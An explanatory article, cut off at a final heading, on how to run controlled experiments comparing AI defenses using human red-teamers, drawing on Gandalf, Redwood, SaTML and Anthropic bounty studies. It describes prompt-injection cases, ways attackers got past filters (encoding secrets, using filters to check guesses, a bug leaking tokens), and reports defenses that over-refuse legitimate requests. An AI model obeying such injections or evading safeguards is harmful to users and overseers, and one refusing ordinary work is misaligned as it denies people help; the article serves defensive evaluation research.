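# Controlled experiments comparing AI defenses using human red-teamers

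## Human attackers, defenses and the parts of a controlled experiment

Companies that offer AI chatbots and agents use defenses, which are measures meant to stop misuse, and need to know how well each one works. One way to find out is to run a controlled experiment, designed like a clinical trial. Researchers recruit people to attack an AI model, randomly assign them to versions of the model that differ only in their defenses, and compare how often or how quickly the attackers succeed. An attacker is a study participant who tries to make the model do what its defense forbids. Security specialists also call attackers red-teamers, after the team that plays the enemy in a military exercise.

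Researchers have run few experiments of this kind. Contests, bug bounties (standing offers of money for reported flaws) and one-off expert testing campaigns are far more common. These find attacks but lack the comparison needed to isolate the defense's effect.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request to get the model to provide something its developer has trained or instructed it to withhold, such as directions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attack defeats, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in an injection. Jailbreaks mostly produce content that is dangerous to the public, while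 injections tend to harm a particular person by leaking their private data or deleting their files.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two examples that begin with an ordinary user request. In the first, a user asks an AI agent to research apartments, and text in one listing leads the agent to recommend it regardless of the user's criteria. In the second, a user asks an agent to answer the overnight email, and one message induces it to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

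Both kinds of attack work because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page or email as one run of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 and locates the mistake with developers: they join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the answer as if a firm boundary had kept the two apart. Current models enforce no such boundary. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, see the same missing separation behind jailbreaks and use "prompt attack" for the whole family. An attack is direct when the attacker types into the model and indirect when the attacker alters a source that the model consults. (Usage is unsettled. Some writers keep "prompt injection" for indirect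 attacks, others apply it to everything.)

Participants in a jailbreak study chat with the model, while those in an injection study write an email or web page and watch whether an agent working for an imaginary user acts on it.

### Kinds of defense

A developer can change the model itself through training. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model toward highly rated ones, which can include refusing dangerous requests. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks that make the model misbehave, then train it to handle them properly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that almost all of the most advanced models undergo adversarial training, but that developers need specific examples of failure to train against, so they have to keep catching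 up as attackers find new ones.

Defenses are easier to add through the system prompt, which developers can change without retraining the model. The system prompt is text that the developer puts before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. A defense can be one sentence in it that forbids the model to disclose some piece of information. Some defenses against prompt injection are more elaborate. Prompt Sandwiching, which Nasr and colleagues describe, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the original task prominent.

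Filters work outside the model. An input filter checks the model's input, and an output filter checks its answer, often together with the request. Either can be as simple as a search for a forbidden word or as complex as a second language model instructed to judge the exchange. When a filter blocks an exchange, a chatbot user generally gets a fixed refusal message instead of the answer, which also gives researchers a clear record of the block. Training and system prompts leave no such record because they only change how the model answers. Pfister and colleagues point out that it can then be hard to determine whether the defense detected an attack.

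Developers often stack these measures so that one layer can catch what another misses, a strategy known as defense in depth. An experiment can test the whole stack as a single defense, but the result won't show how much each layer contributes. To measure what the output filter adds, researchers need to compare the full stack with a version that lacks only the filter.

A defense that blocks every input is perfectly secure but useless, as Pfister and colleagues observe. Milder defenses also block some legitimate requests, and these errors are called false refusals. If researchers counted only successful attacks, the strictest defense would always rank first, so a fair experiment also needs some measure of ordinary use.

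### What a red-teamer does in a session

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes an exercise in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had a two-hour session attacking Minerva-7B, a language model trained on Italian and English text. In one of the nine tasks, the system prompt contained a hidden word and a rule against disclosing it, and the student had to get the model to reveal the word through conversation alone.

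In such a session, the student works mostly by trial and error. The student asks, reads the refusal, guesses what triggered it and tries again, perhaps with different wording or by approaching the subject over several turns. Pfister and colleagues formalize this as a sequence of "transactions", each consisting of one prompt and its feedback. An attacker is adaptive when each prompt depends on the feedback from earlier ones.

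Nasr and colleagues object to testing a defense by replaying a fixed list of known attack prompts. This is cheaper than using human attackers, but the prompts worked on earlier models and were not written with the new defense in mind. As of October 2025, they judged that expert humans routinely outperformed the automated attack methods in the research literature. They concede that human testing is expensive at scale and that people differ in how good they are at it. The expense limits how many attackers a study can recruit. The differences in skill make an experimental design necessary, since a model can survive either because its defense is strong or because its attackers were weak.

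### Arms, outcomes and the defense effect

Researchers call the versions of the model they compare the arms of the experiment. The simplest design has two arms, one with the defense and one without it. Attackers in both arms get the same task, working time and rules for what counts as success, so the defense is the only intended difference.

The outcome is whatever the researchers record for each attacker, such as whether the person broke the defense or how many minutes passed before the first break. Reports often give an attack success rate, which is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. If an attacker sends twenty prompts and only the last gets through, the attack success rate is 5 percent when counted by attempts and 100 percent when counted by attackers. Pfister and colleagues report the attacker failure rate, the share of sessions that end without a break. This rate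 equals one minus the attempt-level success rate only when every session consists of a single attempt.

Suppose each attacker has two possible results, one against the undefended model and one against the defended model. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The difference between them is the defense's effect on that attacker, and the average difference across all attackers is the defense effect. In an example with four invented attackers, a 1 means that the attacker would break the model within two hours, and a 0 means that the attacker would fail.

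| Attacker | Undefended model | Defended model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wei | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The defense stops Rosa and Wei. It makes no difference to Tom, who is good enough to beat it, or to Ines, a beginner who fails either way. The defense effect is 50 percentage points.

No researcher can see this whole table. Once Rosa has spent two hours attacking the defended model, nobody can learn what result she would have had if she had started with the undefended one. If she attacked it afterwards, her second result would mix the effect of two hours of practice with the effect of removing the defense. With two people in each arm, researchers observe only four of the eight individual outcomes.

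Random assignment gets around the blanks. There are six ways to send two of the four attackers to each arm. If Rosa and Tom get the undefended model, both break it, while Wei and Ines both fail against the defended one, so the defense appears to lower the break rate by 100 percentage points. If Rosa and Ines get the undefended model, each arm has one break out of two, and the defense appears to have no effect. Across all six splits, the apparent reductions are 100, 100, 50, 50, 0 and 0 points, which average to the true value of 50. A fair draw makes every split equally likely, so the estimate is unbiased. A single small experiment can still miss badly, but using more attackers makes a large error less likely.

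If the four attackers choose their own models instead of being assigned at random, the comparison is biased again. Suppose Ines picks the undefended model because she is new, and Tom picks the defended one for the challenge. Whichever model Rosa takes, with Wei taking the other, each arm shows one break out of two. The defense looks useless even though it stops half of these attackers, and adding more people who choose the same way would not remove the bias.

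The table also shows that the effect depends on the attackers as much as on the defense. The effect would have been zero with four people like Tom, or with four like Ines. A defense makes a difference only against attackers who are skilled enough to break the undefended model but not the defended one.

Replaying stored prompts avoids the blanks, because a researcher can send the same text to both arms and see both results. But this only measures how each arm responds to fixed text. Tom's stored prompts reflect the model he wrote them against, and they don't include what he would have tried after a new refusal.

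### The Redwood and Gandalf studies

Two published studies combine these parts more fully than any others. One used a few versions of a text filter and a team of paid workers, and the other used a public game.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, hired contractors to attack a filter meant to block descriptions of physical injury in machine-written stories. A contractor started with a short passage that described an injury and edited it until the filter scored it as safe but a human reader would still find the injury. An editing tool highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The team compared four versions of the filter. The baseline was trained on passages based on fan fiction. The second version added adversarial passages written by hand, the third added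 machine paraphrases of successful attacks, and the fourth added passages made with the editing tool. Contractors attacked one version a day, rotating through the four in random order, and the main outcome was the working time per successful passage.

Gandalf is a public web game that Lakera, an AI security company, has run since May 2023. Players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password in its system prompt. From October 1 to November 7, 2024, Lakera ran a randomized version with about 15,400 players. Pfister and colleagues published this trial in 2025. It opened with an undefended level and a level with a weak system prompt. Three middle levels followed in random order. One added a word filter, one added a second model call that judged the exchange, and one had a much longer and stricter system prompt. The last level combined all three measures. Lakera also randomly assigned each player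 one of three OpenAI models and one of three chatbot roles (general assistant, text summarizer, or a bot that discusses only wizards). A session covered one player's time on one level and ended when the player entered the correct password or stopped playing.

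## Why contests, bug bounties and repeated campaigns cannot measure a defense's effect

Red-teaming campaigns, including prize contests, bug bounties and commissioned tests, produce lists of successful attacks. One successful attack proves that the defense can fail, but measuring the defense's effect also requires the same attackers' results without it, which few campaigns collect. Organizers who still want an estimate take their baseline from other people, an earlier campaign or stored prompts. Each substitute introduces differences unrelated to the defense.

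### How the mix of attackers distorts a comparison

Suppose a crowd of experts and novices all have the same working time. Experts break the undefended model 90 percent of the time and the defended model 40 percent of the time. For novices, the rates are 60 and 5 percent. The defense lowers the break rate by 50 percentage points for experts and 55 for novices. If each arm is half experts and half novices, attackers break the undefended model 75 percent of the time and the defended model 22.5 percent of the time, so the true average effect is 52.5 points.

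Suppose instead that attackers choose which model to attack, and that experts prefer a challenge, so they make up 80 percent of the people attacking the defended model and only 20 percent of those attacking the undefended one. The break rate is then 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33 percent on the defended model and 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66 percent on the undefended one. The observed gap is 33 points, although the defense lowers the break rate by at least 50 points for experts and non-experts alike.

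The shortfall arises because different crowds attacked the two models. The people who attacked the defended model broke it 33 percent of the time. They would have broken the undefended model 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 percent of the time, so the defense lowered their success rate by 51 points. But the comparison uses the other crowd's 66 percent in place of their 84. Statisticians call the difference between the two crowds' success rates against the same undefended model, here 66 − 84 = −18 points, selection bias.

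observed gap (33) = effect on the defended model's attackers (51) + selection bias (−18)

The remaining 1.5 points between 51 and 52.5 arise because the defense works slightly less well on experts, who are overrepresented among its attackers.

| Experts among attackers of the undefended model | Experts among attackers of the defended model | Undefended break rate | Defended break rate | Observed gap |
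|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 22.5% | 52.5 points |
| 20% | 80% | 66% | 33% | 33 points |
| 80% | 20% | 84% | 12% | 72 points |

The bias can also make a defense look better than it is, as the last row shows, or make a weak defense look harmful. If a defense lowered each group's rate by only 10 points, to 80 and 50 percent, the crowds in the middle row would break the defended model 74 percent of the time and the undefended one 66 percent.

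An analyst who knew which attackers were experts could compare experts with experts and novices with novices, and recover the 50 and the 55. In practice the labels are crude. Applicants to one bounty described themselves as newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bounty hunters. People with the same label still differ in skill, patience and motive.

### A public challenge with no undefended arm

Anthropic protects some of its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models that filter inputs and outputs. It trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind such filters. Players had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The main prize was for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works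 across all the questions.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a challenge with 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The challenge showed that the defense could be broken. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The challenge cannot measure the effect of the filters, because every player faced them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also has safety training, so we would need to know how long the same people would have taken against that training alone. The filters made an enormous difference if the answer is an hour, but a small one if it is four days. An hour is far more plausible, but that guess rests on general knowledge about jailbreaks, not on anything the challenge measured. Even the five days are hard to interpret, since Anthropic announced cash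 prizes only on February 5, two days after the start.

The 339 people are only those who passed at least one question. The demo drew 13,960 people, who spent over 10,000 hours on it in more than 800,000 chats. Four full passes amount to 1.2 percent of the smaller group and 0.03 percent of the larger. Anthropic applied the filter to focus on players with jailbreaking experience, which is reasonable for describing one system but would also bias a comparison. Beginners could probably pass the first question on an undefended model and be counted, while only stronger attackers would be counted on the defended one.

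The earlier, invitation-only bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. It accepted 405 of about 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No one submitted a universal jailbreak, but the prototype they attacked was so strict that it would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

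The team did use an undefended model as an answer key. A submitted answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a "helpful-only" model, one without training to refuse, gave to the same question. This guards against mistaking a model that lacks knowledge for a well-defended one. There was still no control group, because no one attacked the helpful-only model. The definition of an active participant could not apply to such a group either, because it required at least 15 queries and at least three blocks by the classifiers, which the group's model would not have.

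Sharma and colleagues came closest to a comparison when they replayed a random tenth of the bounty's queries against several versions of the system. About 16 percent succeeded against the helpful-only model and 14 percent against the model with safety training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 percent, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5 percent. All versions received the same text, so differences between attackers can't explain the drop. But 16 percent is oddly low for a model with no training to refuse, which should answer nearly everything. The team attributes this to attackers rewording their questions so heavily to get past the filters that the answers no longer contained the forbidden details. People attacking an undefended model would have had no reason to reword their questions, so the true undefended rate would have been much higher.

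The figures Anthropic cites most often come from a separate automated test, in which 86 percent of synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude with safety training alone and 4.4 percent succeeded against Claude with classifiers. This too is a proper comparison, because both versions faced the same prompts, but it involved no human attackers and tested rebuilt classifiers, not the strict prototype from the bounty. The team had also discarded prompts that failed against a model trained only to be helpful, which raises the 86 percent figure.

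### Earlier campaigns as the baseline

A developer that runs successive bug bounties can compare each new defense with the last. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for four generations of filters. The first has separate input and output classifiers. The second has a single "exchange" classifier that reads the model's answer together with the request. The third runs a classifier that needs little compute on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The fourth, the production version, uses a probe as its first stage, which is a very small classifier that works on the guarded model's internal activity.

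The main outcome is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. An attack is high-risk if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table also includes the prototype bounty and the public challenge.

| Campaign | Guarded model | Attackers | Hours | Messages counted | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
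| Prototype bounty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 183 active | 4,720 | not given | 0 universal; 9 reports answered more than 6 of 10 questions |
| Public challenge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 339 (of 13,960) | 3,700 | over 300,000 chats | 4 full passes, 1 universal |
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not given | not given | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk, 4 of them universal |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | not given | not given | 226,000 queries | 2 high-risk, 1 of them universal |
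| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | not given | not given | 569,000 queries | 5 high-risk, 0 universal |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not given | 1,736 | 198,000 queries | 1 high-risk, 0 universal |

The rate fell from 0.0187 per thousand queries with the separate classifiers to 0.0089 with the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes this drop to the defense, stating that the exchange classifier "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half." The design does not support that causal claim, because each system had its own campaign and nobody assigned attackers to one system or the other.

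According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), a bounty on classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet began with researchers from the previous year's program and ran until May 18, 2025. On May 22, its participants moved to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4 that was also open to new applicants. The second group therefore included people with weeks of practice on a similar defense and an unknown number of newcomers. Practice would make the newer classifier look weaker than it is, while any inexperienced newcomers would make it look stronger.

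The guarded model also changed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. This is sensible, but it is an assumption, and a concurrent arm would have made it unnecessary.

They also changed the rules for the two-stage and production systems. The maximum reward rose to $35,000, while rewards for less universal attacks fell. They replaced four of the eight target questions and handed out the old ones, with their grading rubrics, as practice material. Replacing half the questions could change the results a great deal, since in the prototype bounty the hardest question was broken in only four reports and the easiest in more than thirty. Participants also stopped paying for queries out of a limited credit, which gave them less reason to economize. More queries per break make the system look more robust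 on the chosen measure.

The team divided by the number of queries because this corrects for how much attacking took place. But the count includes only users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused by the classifiers, a rule meant to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. A skilled attacker who rarely triggers the classifiers can fall below 5 percent and be excluded, so the defense under test partly determines whose queries are counted.

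Other measures rank the systems differently. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system are nearly identical per query. The two-stage system looks worse on time, because attackers needed an average of 33 hours for a high-risk break, less than they needed against the exchange classifier. It looks better on universal jailbreaks, because attackers found none against it and one against the exchange classifier.

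The small number of breaks adds to the uncertainty. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk breaks, and attackers found two. If both systems were equally breakable and every query had the same independent chance of success, a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. Breaks by the same person are not independent, so the actual probability could easily be higher.

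The paper's one set of concurrent comparisons also used stored text. The team ran about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming through probes and classifiers, all tuned to refuse 0.1 percent of a set of ordinary chats. A probe combined with a small classifier missed fewer attacks than either did alone. This is good evidence about which filter catches more of those exchanges, but not about how attackers would have adapted to the probe.

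Results depend heavily on who attacks. According to a footnote in the same paper, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside the program did so against the same system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also compares successive tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The increase probably reflects better protection, because so large a difference is hard to attribute to a change of testers, and if the same experts tested both models, practice should have shortened the second search. But the comparison is between two whole models, so it does not show how much any particular safeguard contributed.

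### Contestants who choose their targets

Testing all defenses at the same time removes differences in timing, but when attackers choose their own targets, each defense still faces a different group of attackers. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes one such contest, held at an academic conference on machine-learning security. Teams built defenses for a six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2. A defense could combine extra instructions, a short Python filter and a filter that used a language model. Of 72 submissions, 44 passed a check that the model remained useful for other tasks. Attacking teams then tried to extract the secrets in 137,063 chats and broke every defense at least once.

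Sixty-five teams attacked 44 defenses, but only 1,186 of the 2,860 possible pairings, about 41 percent, occurred. Teams extracted the secret in 610 of those, or 51 percent. Nobody knows what would have happened in the other 1,674. If teams skipped defenses that looked too hard for them, 51 percent is higher than the rate would have been if every team had attacked every defense.

The scoring rules influenced these choices. The first team to break a defense earned a bonus, which rewarded going after easy targets early. Each team that broke a defense reduced its value by 15 percent for everyone, so after ten breaks it was worth about a fifth of its original value. Late in the contest, a strong team had good reason to ignore the popular targets and work on unbroken ones. The rules made the search for weaknesses in all 44 defenses efficient, but they also led different attackers to work on different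 defenses.

They also ranked defenses by how few teams had broken them, regardless of how many had tried. Suppose 40 teams attack one defense and 10 succeed, while 12 attack another and 8 succeed. The second defense ranks higher, although two thirds of its attackers broke it, compared with a quarter for the first.

The contest cannot show why six of its seven best defenses used Llama-2, the model less able to follow instructions. Team Hestia, which built one of the winning defenses, suggested that Llama-2 gives secrets away more readily but only in slightly altered forms, which simple filters catch, whereas GPT-3.5 can follow an attacker's instructions for an elaborate encoding. This may well be right, but the contest did not assign defenders to models or attackers to defenses, so the pattern could also come from differences in who built and who attacked each defense. The contest also did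 not test a model with a secret and no defense, so there was no baseline to show how much any of the 44 entries had achieved.

### What a campaign does establish

Many organizers would say that they wanted to find a serious break before a criminal did, not to measure an effect. They don't need a control group for that. If one person extracts certain information from a system, the claim that nobody can is false, whatever would have happened on another model. If a developer has decided to hold back a release until nobody can find a universal jailbreak, one verified report is enough reason to keep waiting.

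Defenders also have good reason to care more about the best attacker than the average one, because an expert can publish a universal jailbreak that every novice can then copy. The worked example leaves this out by assuming that each person succeeds or fails alone. Sharma and colleagues single out universal jailbreaks because they let people without expertise get reliable answers through all the steps of a dangerous process. An average over attackers working separately would miss this risk, and a large open contest with a prize for the first universal jailbreak is a sensible way to look for one.

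Campaigns also show how defenses fail, which doesn't require an undefended arm. At SaTML, some defenders scrambled the capital letters in the model's output so that a leaked secret would be wrong. One attacking team had the model spell the secret as ordinary words, repeating each word three, four or five times to indicate a digit, a small letter or a capital. Other attackers used the filters to check guesses without using up a scored attempt, because some defenses responded differently when a message contained the exact secret. HackerOne ran Anthropic's bounties, and its *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the benefit of the 2025 challenge as finding fringe cases and areas to re-examine. In the prototype bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a software error that let up to 128 tokens (pieces of text about the length of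 a short word) through after the output classifier had raised an alarm. Further testing exposed attacks that disguised the answer so that it looked harmless without the request, and Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier.

Even when a campaign produces no jailbreak, thousands of hours of failed attempts by motivated people make it unlikely that others with similar skills, tools and incentives would succeed quickly. If one participant does find a jailbreak after 30 hours, that shows 30 hours can be enough for someone equally skilled.

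Red teaming was traditionally used to find vulnerabilities, but its attack success rates are increasingly used to claim that one system is safer than another (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). *Comparison requires valid measurement* compares this to a medical trial. If more patients survived two years on a new treatment than survived three years on the old one, that would not show the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. Attack success rates can be just as mismatched when they come from different questions, definitions of success or kinds of attack, and a confidence interval does not correct the mismatch.

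Some decisions do depend on such a comparison. The exchange classifier took about 50 percent more computing power to run than the system it replaced. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many breaks it prevented, and comparing 13 breaks by one crowd with 2 by another cannot establish that number.

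## Choosing the comparison model and matching how strict the defenses are

A developer who already runs one filter and is considering a more expensive one needs to know how many breaks the new filter would prevent that the old one lets through. The developer can estimate this by randomly assigning attackers to the old filter or the new one. Comparing the new filter with an arm that has no filter instead measures how much protection the new filter gives in total.

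A defense's measured effect can vary widely with the comparison model. Suppose that 90 percent of attackers break an undefended model, 30 percent break it behind the old filter and 20 percent break it behind the new one. The new filter lowers the success rate by 70 percentage points compared with no defense, but by only 10 compared with the old filter. The 70-point figure applies to a company with no protection, and the 10-point figure to one that already runs the old filter. A company choosing between two vendors needs both products as arms of the experiment.

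Redwood's four arms were all filters, so the study measures the effect of adversarial training on a filter but not the effect of adding a filter to an unfiltered story generator. Ziegler and colleagues tried to make the versions differ only in their training examples. They trained each version on 166,210 labeled passages, randomly removing one ordinary passage for each adversarial passage they added. They also trained each version 25 times with different settings and kept the run that missed the fewest injuries. However, 62 percent of the passages made with the editing tool described an injury, compared with 10 percent of the original ones. Some of the improvement could therefore come from seeing more injuries rather than trickier ones, although the team reduced this imbalance by repeating injury examples during training.

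### When an undefended arm is uninformative or unsafe

When Gandalf's chatbot acted as a general assistant, 89.3 percent of players passed the undefended opening level, and those who passed needed about 1.5 prompts on average. Pfister and colleagues attribute the failures to people who misunderstood the game or lost interest. An undefended arm like this mostly measures how many people give up. Putting half of a study's attackers in it would confirm an expected result and leave fewer people to test the defenses.

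Everyone played Gandalf's opening level first, so it was not really an arm of the experiment. Only players who beat both that level and the weak system prompt reached the randomized levels, and the model they faced probably affected how many did. Pfister and colleagues therefore measure only the security that each middle level adds to the weak prompt.

An undefended arm is more useful when the unprotected model is already hard to attack. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that deletes instructions aimed at an AI from the emails and web pages an agent reads. Experts tried to plant one email in an agent's inbox that would make it leak summaries of other emails or send a message of the attacker's choosing. Of the emails they tried, 34 percent succeeded without the tool and 2.8 percent succeeded with it. About two thirds of attacks would have failed without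 the tool, so someone who saw only the second figure might wrongly credit it with stopping 97 percent of them.

Even so, the comparison was not randomized, because the experts could switch the tool off whenever they wanted to explore the agent's weaknesses. The reported success rates are all consistent with a single pool of 355 emails, which suggests that the team ran the same emails through each version. If so, the 34 percent rate is based partly on emails that people wrote to get past the tool, and it may differ from the rate they would have achieved against an agent that was unprotected from the start.

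For dangerous topics, an undefended arm would mean giving recruits a model that readily explains how to make a weapon. Researchers who want to compare defenses using human red-teamers can use an existing defense as the baseline, or replace the dangerous task with a harmless one.

### What a harmless task leaves out

Password extraction is a convenient substitute because a leaked password hurts nobody and the game can score an attack automatically when the player types it in. Redwood similarly chose descriptions of injury because people without special training could recognize a failure and a small model could do the filtering reasonably well.

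However, some defenses and attacks work differently on the substitute. Gandalf's word filter blocks any answer containing the password, which is possible only because the developer knows the exact string to look for. No such string exists for weapon-making instructions. Safety training is also hard to test this way, because developers train models to refuse weapons questions, while the rule against revealing a password appears only in the system prompt.

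A password is also easier to recover from a disguised answer than complicated instructions are. A player who gets the model to spell it backwards has won. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much disguise reduces accuracy on harder material by giving Claude Opus 4 graduate-level science questions. It answered 74 percent correctly under normal conditions, but only 32 and 49 percent under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. An attack that would count as a complete success in a password game may therefore produce a recipe full of mistakes. However, the wide gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

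### Why attack results alone favor strict defenses

Das and colleagues also tested a detector that halts an agent whenever it flags a possible prompt injection. On AgentDojo, an automated benchmark of tasks such as managing email and booking travel, the detector cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 35 percent to zero. But when there was no attack, the agent completed only 7 percent of its tasks, down from 69 percent. Their own tool let 3.5 percent of attacks through, and the agent completed 77 percent of tasks.

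The same detector looked much less disruptive on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73 to 62 percent. Researchers therefore need to measure strictness on requests like those the defense will receive.

Many legitimate requests look like attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber-defense competition and found that models refused 12.2 percent of the requests. They refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of equivalent requests without such words. Professionals can often find help elsewhere, but *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) points out that refusing medical, legal or mental-health questions may do the most harm to people who can't.

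### Matching strictness before the attack

Redwood's filter gives each passage a score for how likely it is to describe an injury, and blocks passages that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes any version harder to beat, whatever its training. If Redwood had set one version's threshold much lower than another's, the attack times would have reflected that choice as well as the training. Ziegler and colleagues therefore set the thresholds by a common rule before the attacks began:

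1. For each of a set of story openings, they generated between 4 and 100 pairs of continuations without any filter.
2. Contractors chose the better continuation in each pair or called a tie, which counted as half a win for each.
3. For every possible threshold, the team calculated how often the continuations that passed the filter had won. A filter with no effect on quality would score 50 percent, and an opening for which nothing passed counted as a loss.
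4. For each version, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval above 48 percent.

The team made every version as strict as possible without noticeably reducing quality. They then checked the result by generating new continuations for 5,000 openings and having people compare them with unfiltered ones.

| Version of the filter | Threshold | Preference for filtered text | Harmless passages blocked |
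|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.174% | 49.3% | 25.5% |
| With handwritten attacks | 0.208% | 49.6% | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases added | 0.174% | 49.2% | 27.8% |
| With tool-made attacks added | 0.180% | 49.4% | 24.5% |

The last version took attackers about twice as long to beat as the baseline and blocked the fewest harmless passages, so greater strictness cannot explain its advantage. The two middle versions blocked slightly more harmless text than the baseline, which could explain some of their smaller gains.

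Blocking a quarter of harmless text did little damage here because the system could discard a continuation and generate another, up to 100 times, and readers would see only the one that passed. The same rate would make most chatbots much less useful, because someone who asks a specific question has less use for a substitute answer. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their filter's reliability to these strict thresholds and say that other kinds of text generation need testing.

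Developers can also match the refusal rate directly. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their older and newer filters so that each would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. The rates still differed in the first week of real use, when the older system refused 0.073 percent of requests and the newer exchange classifier refused 0.038 percent. The systems guarded different models, which may have received different requests. Being stricter gave the older system an advantage, but it still had the higher rate of breaks.

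### Measuring the cost separately

A system prompt has no threshold to adjust. For Gandalf, Pfister and colleagues left the defenses as they were and measured their effect on legitimate users separately. Since everyone who plays Gandalf is an attacker, the researchers had to find ordinary requests elsewhere. They took 1,000 from a public set of chatbot conversations and wrote another 60 that were legitimate but looked suspicious, such as a request for tips on protecting a password. They sent every prompt to each combination of defense and model, with the chatbot in its general role. They counted a refusal as false only if the chatbot had answered the same prompt at the undefended level.

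Reusing the same text is reasonable here because an ordinary user, unlike an attacker, asks the same first question whatever defense is running.

| Defense | False refusals, ordinary prompts | False refusals, borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak system prompt | 0 to 3.2% | 0 to 6.0% |
| Word filter | 2.4 to 8.7% | 23.7 to 28.0% |
| Second model call | 0.3 to 6.5% | 1.7 to 14.0% |
| Strong system prompt | 0.1 to 5.6% | 3.5 to 20.0% |
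| All three combined | 1.9 to 11.0% | 26.3 to 42.0% |

The ranges cover the three OpenAI models, and GPT-3.5, the oldest, had the highest rate in every row. Much of the combined defense's downside comes from the word filter, which blocks any message containing "password" or "secret".

Pfister and colleagues summarize the effect on users as the session completion rate, the share of legitimate sessions in which the defense blocks nothing. Each test session here was a single prompt, so the rate is one minus the false refusal rate. They then combine it with security in a single score, which they call developer utility:

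V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

Q is security, measured here by the attacker failure rate, and R is the session completion rate. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and is how much the developer cares about legitimate users relative to stopping attackers. The best defense blocks everything at λ = 0 and nothing at λ = 1.

With GPT-4o-mini and the borderline prompts, the strong system prompt had an attacker failure rate of 0.88 and a completion rate of 0.881, while the second model call had 0.56 and 0.983. The strong prompt scores higher when the two rates have equal weight (0.88 to 0.77), but the second call scores higher when the completion rate has a weight of λ = 0.9 (0.94 to 0.88). The two defenses tie at a λ of about 0.76, so which one is better depends on how a developer weighs the two rates.

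The choice of test prompts matters just as much. On the ordinary prompts, the strong system prompt had a higher attacker failure rate and slightly fewer false refusals than the second model call, so it ranks higher at every λ below 1. It did worse on the borderline set, where it refused about seven prompts and the second model call refused one. With so few prompts, the 95 percent intervals for the refusal rates are wide and overlap (4.9 to 22.9 percent for the strong prompt, 0.04 to 9.1 percent for the second model call).

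No experiment can determine the weight λ, so reports are more useful when they give Q and R separately and let readers choose their own weights. A defense can also make answers worse without causing refusals, which the completion rate doesn't measure. With the strong system prompt, GPT-4's typical answer to an ordinary request was about 15 percent shorter than the undefended model's.

### Why Gandalf's replay is not a randomized result

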